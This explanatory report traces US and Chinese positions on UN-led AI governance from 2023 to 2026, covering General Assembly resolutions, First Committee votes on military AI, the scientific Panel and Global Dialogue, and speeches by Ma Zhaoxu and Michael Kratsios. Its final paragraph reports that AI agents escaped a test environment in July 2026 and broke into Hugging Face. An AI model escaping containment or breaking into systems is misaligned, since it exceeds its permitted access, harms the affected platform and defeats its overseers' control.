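# US and Chinese Approaches to UN-Led AI Governance, 2023 to 2025

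## How the UN handles AI and where the two governments started in 2023

The United Nations (UN) is the only organisation in which nearly every government discusses artificial intelligence (AI), but its members disagree about how much it should govern the technology. From 2023 to 2025, China argued that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, but eighteen months later a White House official told the Security Council that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American statement as a sharp break with earlier policy and China's position as broadly unchanged.

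### What the Assembly and the Council can do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations, which members are free to ignore. Its decisions about the organisation itself do take effect. It can create new bodies, such as a panel of experts or an annual meeting, and it approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. Budget decisions need the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, so a country that pays a large share cannot block spending with its vote alone.

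The Security Council has fifteen members and much stronger powers. All UN members agree in the Charter to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council can order sanctions or military action once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting no. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

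The Security Council could impose sanctions or similar measures over AI only if it found a threat to the peace and neither the United States nor China vetoed the decision. Binding rules could also come from a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Each government can therefore avoid being bound by UN rules on AI, but it cannot veto a General Assembly resolution that sets up a panel or a conference.

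### Co-sponsorship and consensus

Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for students who simulate UN meetings. Adoption by consensus means that no member asked for a vote, and a single request is enough to force one. States that dislike a draft can still let it pass and then explain their reservations.

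The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a companion guide, explains why a government might let through a text it does not fully support. The government may have no strong view, or it may have "considerable objections" and find it hard to vote yes, but still give way because the vast majority wants the text. Some powerful countries dislike voting because it gives them no more weight than the smallest member. The habit of consensus also gives every delegation bargaining power, because one formal objection can block consensus and sponsors will often weaken a draft to avoid that. A delegation that pushes too far risks the others calling a vote, winning it and taking back the concessions.

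Co-sponsorship is good evidence that a government wanted a resolution, whereas silence at the adoption shows only that the government could accept it. The state that writes a draft is its main sponsor, and other states can sign a form to add their names. An official reads out the late signatories before the adoption, and all the names go into the meeting record but not the published resolution. Press reports can obscure the difference between support and silence. *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies*, in the Washington newspaper Roll Call, reported that the UN had "unanimously" passed the March 2024 resolution, but in fact no state had asked for a vote.

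### Four meanings of "UN-led"

People who argue for or against UN-led governance of AI can mean different things by it. The least demanding version is a forum where every government has a seat, compares its policies with the others', and then does as it sees fit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting the UN launched in September 2025, is one example.

The UN can also provide scientific assessments. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. They give member states a common account of the facts, without requiring them to act on it.

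Capacity-building means helping countries, mostly developing ones, gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use AI. The term covers promises of very different sizes, since a data centre costs far more than a course for officials.

A regulator would set binding rules and check whether states and companies obey them. It would need a legal basis, inspectors or another way to learn what happens inside AI companies, and penalties for breaking the rules.

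Much of the dispute between Washington and Beijing depends on what a speaker means by UN governance of AI. The General Assembly can arrange talks, a scientific panel and training on its own authority, but a regulator requires a treaty or the Security Council. A government can want the talks and training and still refuse inspectors. A government that says it opposes "global governance" may or may not object to a scientific panel.

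### The Security Council debate of 18 July 2023

All four ideas came up when the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom called during its presidency. According to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and offered three existing bodies as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets technical standards, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published research. Guterres wanted the new entity to gather expertise, help countries benefit from AI, and run "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". A state could support much of this and reject the rest. As a first step, Guterres promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the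 year.

Zhang Jun, speaking for China, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN in working out guiding principles for AI, but did not yet use the words "main channel". He said that many of the Secretary-General's proposals deserved study, but took no clearer position on the new entity. He said developing countries should have equal access to AI products and services and more voice and decision-making power. He also accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others.

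Zhang also wanted people to be able to press a pause button at critical moments. He called on the international community to set up mechanisms for risk warning and response, but did not say which institution should run them. He said countries should remain free to build governance systems "in line with their own national conditions". He asked the Security Council for studies of how AI affects conflicts and for measures to add to the UN's tools for peace. Overall, he was asking for a universal forum and help for poorer countries, but not for a UN regulator with power over China's own AI industry.

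Jeffrey DeLaurentis, for the United States, began with domestic measures: President Biden's meeting with AI companies in May, a voluntary framework for managing risk, and a blueprint for an AI bill of rights. He welcomed UN work on AI tools for humanitarian aid and early warning, and praised the AI for Good summit that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had just held. He urged all members to endorse a declaration on the military use of AI, which the United States had drafted and was promoting on its own. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He did not address the Secretary-General's proposal for a new entity.

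Zhang, of China, and DeLaurentis, of the United States, hardly disagreed openly about the UN's role. Zhang wanted the UN at the centre, with others coordinating under its framework, while DeLaurentis treated it as one useful venue among several, alongside companies and civil society. DeLaurentis went further than Zhang in one respect, because he wanted the Council to keep discussing when and how to act against governments and others that misuse AI to undermine peace. That was closer to the Council's binding powers than anything Zhang requested, although a call for more discussion commits nobody to much.

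The setting probably explains some of this restraint. The Council deals with peace and security, and several members thought it was the wrong forum for AI. Brazil warned against the temptation to "overly securitize" AI and preferred the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Ghana made a similar argument. Smaller states supported binding rules. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework, Gabon wanted regulation with control mechanisms, and Mozambique wanted states to negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk appeared. Among the permanent members, Russia flatly opposed any "supranational oversight bodies" for AI, a position the United States did not express in 2023.

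### American work outside the UN in 2023

Three days after the debate, Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, to protect model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The administration had consulted twenty governments on these promises, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria but not China. For the next steps abroad, the fact sheet points to "allies and partners", the G7, a planned British summit and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of states that cooperate on AI projects. Only one sentence mentions the UN, noting that talks were also under way there.

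On 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Canada and four European countries) welcomed a code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance". The leaders told their ministers to continue working with the Global Partnership and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and to consult developing economies. The statement did not mention the UN. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and could only react to what they produced.

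China and the United States both attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, and were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, endorsed its declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) acknowledges that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and commits the signatories to support an international network of safety research. It names the UN only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals, and otherwise refers to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". That wording suited both governments because each could interpret it as including the forum it preferred.

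China's delegates did not treat the summit as a rival to the UN. Vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the delegation called the event an important platform for dialogue, asked for more representation of developing countries, and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier.

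On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies to agree on cooperation in testing new models. The list in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) includes the United States but not China. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, explained that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, since Britain engaged with China where it could while protecting itself against risks, according to the Reuters reporters Sandle, Coulter and colleagues. For China, the meeting was a fair example of the small club that Zhang had complained about in July. But China had attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration, so its preference for the UN did not rule out working elsewhere, at least where it was included.

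Biden's executive order of 30 October directed the government to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework", as quoted in *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (American Society of International Law, 2024). An unnamed administration official later told Roll Call that the company commitments had supplied the outline for the G7 code, and that the Bletchley text and the March 2024 resolution had the same source. By that account, Washington worked out the substance with companies and allies, then took it to the Assembly for wider support. However, the official had an interest in making the process sound orderly. American diplomats also spent months negotiating the UN text, so other governments had some influence on it.

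The table lists the main events of the period. The entries for 2024 and 2025 come mostly from the American Society of International Law and CSIS.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | The Security Council holds its first debate on AI |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 18 October 2023 | Xi Jinping launches the Global AI Governance Initiative |
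| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders welcome a code of conduct; Biden issues an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | China and the United States both endorse the Bletchley Declaration |
| 21 March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the US-led resolution 78/265 by consensus |
| July 2024 | The Assembly adopts the China-led resolution 78/311, on capacity-building, by consensus |
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which calls for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI |
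| February 2025 | China signs the declaration of the Paris AI summit; the United States declines |
| July 2025 | Both governments publish AI action plans; China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization |
| August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, on the Panel and the Dialogue, by consensus |
| 24 September 2025 | Michael Kratsios, a White House official, rejects "centralized control and global governance" of AI in the Security Council |
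| 25 September 2025 | The UN launches the Dialogue; the United States stays away |

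## What the two governments agreed to and voted on at the UN

### The American resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote. American diplomats wrote the draft. US officials said the talks took about three months, including some 42 hours of negotiating sessions and "heated conversations" with China and Russia. More than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed the text, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China co-sponsored it but seems to have joined late. The 11 March draft, in the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists 55 sponsors but not China.

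The firmest language concerns human rights, which states must respect, protect and promote at every stage from an AI system's design to its retirement. The Assembly calls on all states to stop using, or never start using, any AI system that cannot be run without breaking human rights law or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. But it names no such systems and assigns no one to identify them. Each government judges its own systems, so even one that others accuse of abuses could sponsor the text without admitting anything.

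In most of the rest of the resolution, the Assembly encourages states to have AI systems tested before release, to let users and outsiders report faults and misuse, to label AI-generated content, and to reduce bias. States should do this "in line with their national priorities and circumstances", which gives them much discretion. In a long passage on development, the Assembly asks for money, technical help and technology transfer for poorer countries, but the transfer is to be "on mutually agreed terms", so owners of technology can refuse.

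In the final paragraph, the Assembly acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on trustworthy AI. With this wording, Washington treated the UN as a proper place to discuss standards for AI but gave it no new powers. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, went further when she introduced the draft, saying, as Mishra reports, that the United States intended it to complement the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and the talks on a global digital compact. Those efforts later produced the Panel that the United States voted against.

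The resolution covers only non-military AI, which made agreement easier by keeping weapons out of the negotiation. But Thomas-Greenfield hoped the talks would serve as a model for discussing AI in peace and security, including its responsible military use.

### China's resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which China had drafted. More than 140 states sponsored it, including the United States, so each government had now sponsored the other's resolution. The preamble reaffirms the American resolution and repeats most of its definition of trustworthy AI. One part it leaves out is that AI systems should be "privacy preserving", and the Chinese text does not mention privacy at all.

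| | 78/265 (US-led) | 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote trustworthy AI that helps meet the UN's development goals for 2030 | Get developing countries more help with building AI capacity |
| Human rights | Protect rights throughout a system's life; stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Respect human rights; no call to stop using any system |
| Development | Funding, technical help, and technology transfer on agreed terms | Much the same, plus training courses, joint laboratories and a report by the Secretary-General |
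| Trade and technology barriers | A "non-discriminatory business environment", mentioned in a long paragraph on business and competition | The same phrase, in a paragraph of its own |
| Role given to the UN | Helping to reach global consensus on trustworthy AI | A "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Exclusions | Military AI | Military AI |

The wording on trade matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In the American resolution, the Assembly recognises a need for more collaboration to promote a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. In the Chinese one, it calls on the international community to provide that environment and notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hold back AI development. A Chinese diplomat could cite both passages against the chip restrictions, while an American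 diplomat could answer that neither resolution mentions export controls and that the United States considers its own lawful. Both governments were therefore able to agree to the wording without settling their dispute over the restrictions.

The Chinese resolution gave the UN a smaller role in AI than China's ambassador had wanted in July 2023, when he called for the UN to coordinate the writing of principles for AI. Its wording is similar, but it places the UN's "central and coordinating role" in "international development cooperation", a field where the UN already has large agencies. On AI itself, the Assembly says that the UN has "an important role to play" in capacity-building. On paper, the American resolution gave the UN a larger part in AI governance than the Chinese one did. China may have asked for a larger UN role and dropped the request to win sponsors, or it may have wanted a text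 about aid from the start.

### From the advisory body to the Panel and the Dialogue

Both resolutions referred to the forthcoming final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that Secretary-General Guterres had promised in July 2023. The report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published in September 2024 and recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. On 22 September, while Biden was still president, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to create such a panel and dialogue but left the details for later.

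Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on those details. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office, so nearly all of the negotiation took place under his administration. Delegates went through a first full draft five times in April and May, and the facilitators issued four revised drafts by 17 July.

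The hardest question was how much influence governments should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence its work. Governments agreed more on keeping technology companies at a distance. They also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors' money.

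Oweke writes about blocs, not about the United States or China individually. China usually works with developing countries in such talks as part of the Group of 77 and China, so it probably shared their wish for a government role. Its own demands are harder to identify because the positions of such a large bloc are compromises among its members. When the Assembly adopted the result, Iraq's delegate said on the group's behalf that it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities of capacity-building and a real voice for developing countries.

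A change late in the talks limited the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The United Nations' June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned that domain only in describing the Compact. The United Nations draft of 17 July applied the limit directly to the two bodies' activities, and the final text kept it. The drafts do not show who asked for the change.

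The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The UN's official summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, contains no American statement or reservation on it. That same morning, the US delegation demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, but it chose not to do the same with the AI resolution.

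### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. This is roughly a compromise between the two sides Oweke describes, since governments can nominate candidates and approve the list but have no right to approve what the Panel writes.

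Each year the Panel produces a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it can inform governments' choices but may not tell them what to choose. The Panel can also write shorter briefs on particular themes. It has no authority to inspect companies or demand data from them.

The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for at most two days a year, alongside other UN events in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its subjects include safety, human rights, capacity gaps, open-source models, and ways to make different national rules work together. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. The nearest thing to a negotiation comes with the 2027 meeting, when the co-chairs are to consult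 governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will only feed into a review of the Compact.

Both bodies also have limited money and time. The UN secretariat must support them "within existing resources", and any further support depends on voluntary contributions, which donors must make publicly. The Assembly may decide at its session beginning in September 2027 whether the arrangements should continue.

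### Recorded votes on military AI

All these texts left out military AI, which the Assembly was discussing separately in its First Committee, where all members consider disarmament. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea presented a resolution on AI in the military domain. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and North Korea and Russia voted against it (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States voted in favour (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

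The same sponsors proposed a follow-up resolution in 2025, and the committee approved it on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China voted yes. The figures are from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025); Klare gives a slightly higher number in favour. The committee also voted separately on seven of the operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's decisions and requests, and China supported all seven. Only the United States opposed the paragraph on applying international law, including human rights law, to military AI.

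The main addition since 2024 was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, open to all states and to companies, academics and civil society. The secretariat estimated its cost at about $78,000. According to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate said the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked leading towards a global regime with "centralized control" over AI and American forces, and that the United States welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries.

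A three-day discussion with no power to make decisions is far from such a regime. The American argument was about where the talks could lead, and it has some basis, because the subjects for Geneva included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps" and the sponsors said they did not assume a fixed endpoint. A government that wants no UN rules might prefer to object before anyone drafts them. At the same meeting, the US delegation joined the consensus on a new permanent UN mechanism for computer security, with reservations about cost and about references to gender and development goals. Its objection was therefore narrower than a refusal to discuss technology at the UN.

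Russia cast the same vote as the United States, but for almost the opposite reasons. Its delegate complained that the sponsors were promoting a Western idea of "responsible use", exaggerating the risks, and favouring meetings that excluded some states. He suggested discussing military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, at no extra cost, whereas the United States preferred to discuss it outside the UN.

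On 31 October, the committee had voted on a Mexican resolution about the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It mainly called for humans to keep control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it, and China abstained. France and the United Kingdom had supported the Dutch and Korean text, so their opposition here probably had more to do with nuclear weapons than with the UN's role in AI. The same could be partly true of the United States.

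The full Assembly later adopted both resolutions with similar results, and also adopted one on autonomous weapons. The tallies and positions below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and the First Committee's voting list.

| Resolution (2025) | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Against | For |
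| AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |

### The February 2026 vote on the Panel

The Assembly had agreed to create the Panel six months earlier, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on its 40 proposed members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The 117 were a majority of the UN's members, but about 70 members did not vote.

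WTOP reports that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, accused the UN of a "significant overreach" in setting up the Panel and said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* adds that the US objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and considered the Dialogue an overreach too. Lovelace wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

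The charge of dictating is hard to reconcile with the Panel's terms, which forbid it to prescribe policy. The complaint of overreach is more serious, because a government can reasonably fear that an official scientific report will become the basis for later rules, as some hope it will. But the United States had allowed the same terms to pass in August and, as far as the official summary shows, did not raise this concern.

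China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China's priorities had changed little since its own 2024 resolution. The Group of 77 and China regretted that anyone had called a vote. In the same discussion, the United Kingdom asked the Panel to publish its procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

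### How much weight the votes can bear

None of the three resolutions requires a state to change a law, admit an inspector or share a chip, so joining the consensus, and even co-sponsoring in 2024, committed Washington and Beijing to very little. The August 2025 adoption is even weaker evidence of US support. Either the Trump administration already disliked the Panel and did not think a fight worthwhile, or its position hardened over the following months. In September, a White House official publicly rejected "centralized control" of AI, which fits both explanations.

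The United States had to request the February vote itself, and only one other country supported it, while its closest allies voted the other way. Governments seldom accept that kind of isolation over something they consider harmless. The United States also reversed its position on military AI. It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, and the main addition to the new one was a short meeting. The change of administration explains this reversal better than the change in the text does.

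China's "yes" votes should be read as cautiously as the consensus texts, because most of the resolutions it supported required nothing difficult of it. Its abstentions on the nuclear command and autonomous weapons resolutions are more revealing, because those resolutions dealt with forces that China itself commands.

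## What each government said about a UN role

Chinese officials gave much the same reasons for their position on a UN role from 2023 to 2026. American officials gave different reasons under Biden than under Trump, although neither administration wanted the UN to regulate AI.

### China's documents

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative, a short list of principles, calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and for developing countries to have more say in the rules. It also calls for suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that receive it. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, and wants a system for testing AI according to its level of risk.

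The Initiative goes further on a UN role than the Chinese documents that followed. In it, China supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. Three months earlier, China's ambassador had avoided a clear answer when Guterres proposed such a body. But the Initiative gives the institution no powers, and China commits itself to little by supporting talks.

At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, China published a longer and more practical text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025). Most of its thirteen points concern development: power supplies and data centres, open-source software, shared data, joint laboratories and training. One point, on safety, covers risk assessment, testing, ways to trace misuse, and sharing information about threats, but assigns none of this to the UN. For technical standards, China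 points to existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union.

The eleventh point, on carrying out the Global Digital Compact, calls on countries to use the UN as the "main channel", help developing countries close the digital divide, and build a governance system that respects "national sovereignty and developmental differences". It also supports the Panel and the Dialogue.

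Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, repeated this case in two speeches at the UN in September 2025. On 24 September he told the Security Council that AI must stay under human control, asked the Council to consider misuse by terrorists and criminals, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. In the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he supports "a central role" for the UN. The summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) uses "main channel" instead. The two are probably translations of the same Chinese phrase.

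The next day, at the launch of the Dialogue, Ma set out five principles taken from the Global Governance Initiative, a general programme for reforming international institutions that Xi had announced a few weeks earlier. The table is based on Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*.

| Principle | What Ma asked for |
|---|---|
| Sovereign equality | Every country may develop AI and take part in decisions; developing countries get a greater voice |
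| International rule of law | Governments keep to the UN Charter and resist "overstretching" national security; AI does not become a tool of hegemony |
| Multilateralism | The UN is the main channel; countries gradually build rules and standards that have broad consensus |
| A people-centred approach | AI advances human civilisation, and all countries share the benefits |
| Real actions | Countries carry out the Compact and China's own resolution on capacity-building |

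### The complaint about national security

Ma's criticism of "overstretching" national security was clearly aimed at American restrictions on chip exports, though he did not name the United States. Washington introduced these in October 2022 and included chip-making machines, arguing that such technology could help the Chinese military. In his Security Council speech, Ma also condemned "high fences around a small yard", almost the same words the Biden administration had used for its policy of strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. Beijing believes the controls are no longer narrow and that security has become an excuse for holding back a competitor.

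This complaint predates Trump's second term. In December 2024, Biden's diplomats held a signature event on AI during the American presidency of the Security Council, according to the United Nations. *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to oppose "discriminatory barriers".

American officials can answer that a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a system for military planning, and that a government cannot wait for proof of harm. China similarly cited national security in April 2025, when it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. Ma's principle includes no test for telling a fair security measure from an excessive one, so each side can apply it to the other. In August 2025, however, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell some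 AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. This weakened its case, because it is harder to call a restriction purely a security measure after agreeing to lift it for money.

### Does "main channel" mean a regulator?

China would probably not accept a UN regulator with power over its AI companies. Ma wanted rules and standards with "broad consensus", which in practice would let any major power hold up a rule it disliked. China's Action Plan ties UN governance to respect for sovereignty. A regulator would have to examine Chinese companies' models and sometimes overrule the Chinese authorities, who already require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Nothing in these documents suggests that China would accept that. In them, China supports a universal forum, scientific advice and capacity-building, three of the four things that "UN-led" can mean.

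Before the General Assembly met in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States supported the call, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). This also suggests that China was not eager for a global regulator, although it may instead have disliked the wording or the mostly European sponsorship.

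Defenders of China's approach can say that China never promised a regulator. Many countries have no seat in the G7 or the OECD, but at the UN they can at least hear the arguments and help choose the topics for discussion. Pakistan's defence minister told the Council in September 2025 that AI governance must rest on the UN's legitimacy, and called China's capacity-building resolution a landmark. Standards can also spread without inspectors if enough governments and companies find them useful.

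Critics reply that China gains a good deal from the policy and gives up little. They say it can present itself as the champion of poorer countries, win an audience for its complaints about chips, and use sovereignty to protect censorship at home. The critics are right that making the UN the "main channel" for AI governance would place few limits on China. That is no reason for other countries to stay away from the UN, where the United States obtained strong language on human rights in 2024.

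### From Biden to Trump

When the General Assembly adopted the American resolution in March 2024, Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield said that its members had together chosen to govern AI "rather than let it govern us". She meant that countries would agree on principles and apply them at home. The Biden administration still did its more detailed work with companies and allies, and it kept its export controls on chips.

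The Trump administration's first clear break came at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when the United States refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI signed by about 60 countries, including China. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. He asked for international rules that encourage AI "rather than strangle" it. The United Kingdom did not sign either, but it complained that the text was vague about governance and did not cover national security enough, so refusing to sign did not by itself prove hostility to the UN. However, the signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to the Panel and the Dialogue, which the United States did not do.

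*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, discusses international bodies under a heading about countering Chinese influence. It lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others, and says too many of their efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It also says Chinese companies are trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

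The list includes the G7, whose work on AI the United States had helped to lead less than two years before. Its inclusion shows that the Trump administration objected to the content of international AI policy as much as to the UN. The plan called for American diplomats to stay in these bodies and use their position to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. Two months later, the United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue, where its diplomats could have made those arguments.

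### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the Council on 24 September 2025, directly after Ma. His best-known sentence has been reported in two versions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as rejecting efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN transcript and the official summary, the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, both have "centralized control in global governance". The second version could leave room for a looser kind of global governance, but his 2026 statements make the first a better guide to his meaning.

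Kratsios appealed to sovereignty, saying that a good future with AI depends on free citizens, prudent and cooperative statesmen, and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not on "bureaucratic management". China's diplomats could have agreed with much of that. The argument is a weak objection to the Panel and the Dialogue, because neither can overrule a national law. It is a stronger objection to a future treaty, though the United States could decline to join one. Somalia's president raised a different concern about sovereignty, telling the same meeting that Africa risked "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and data that its countries depend on. Formal independence does not protect a country from this if it has to import its AI.

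Kratsios also argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how. One plausible explanation is that complicated rules burden small companies more than large ones, so fewer survive, and a government can control a few companies more easily than many. A world regulator would add another danger, because authoritarian states would help run it.

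People who distrust their own governments have good reason to consider this argument, but power over AI was already concentrated without any global regulator. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, had told the Council about an hour earlier that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, because developers have relied on ever more data and computing power. Regulation might make that concentration worse, but some rules, such as open technical standards or a duty to share test results, could help smaller competitors.

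In the harshest passage, Kratsios described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. He gave no evidence against any of these concerns. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, had just told the Council that scientists did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions, and that governments should plan for a loss of control even if it was unlikely. Kratsios dismissed that risk but acknowledged that misused AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen "systems of political control".

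That distinction became harder to defend in July 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment that month and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was far from an existential disaster, but it was a loss of control over AI that people could recognize whatever their ideology. The administration still had supporters on this point, including Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called the fears overblown, according to Roytburg.

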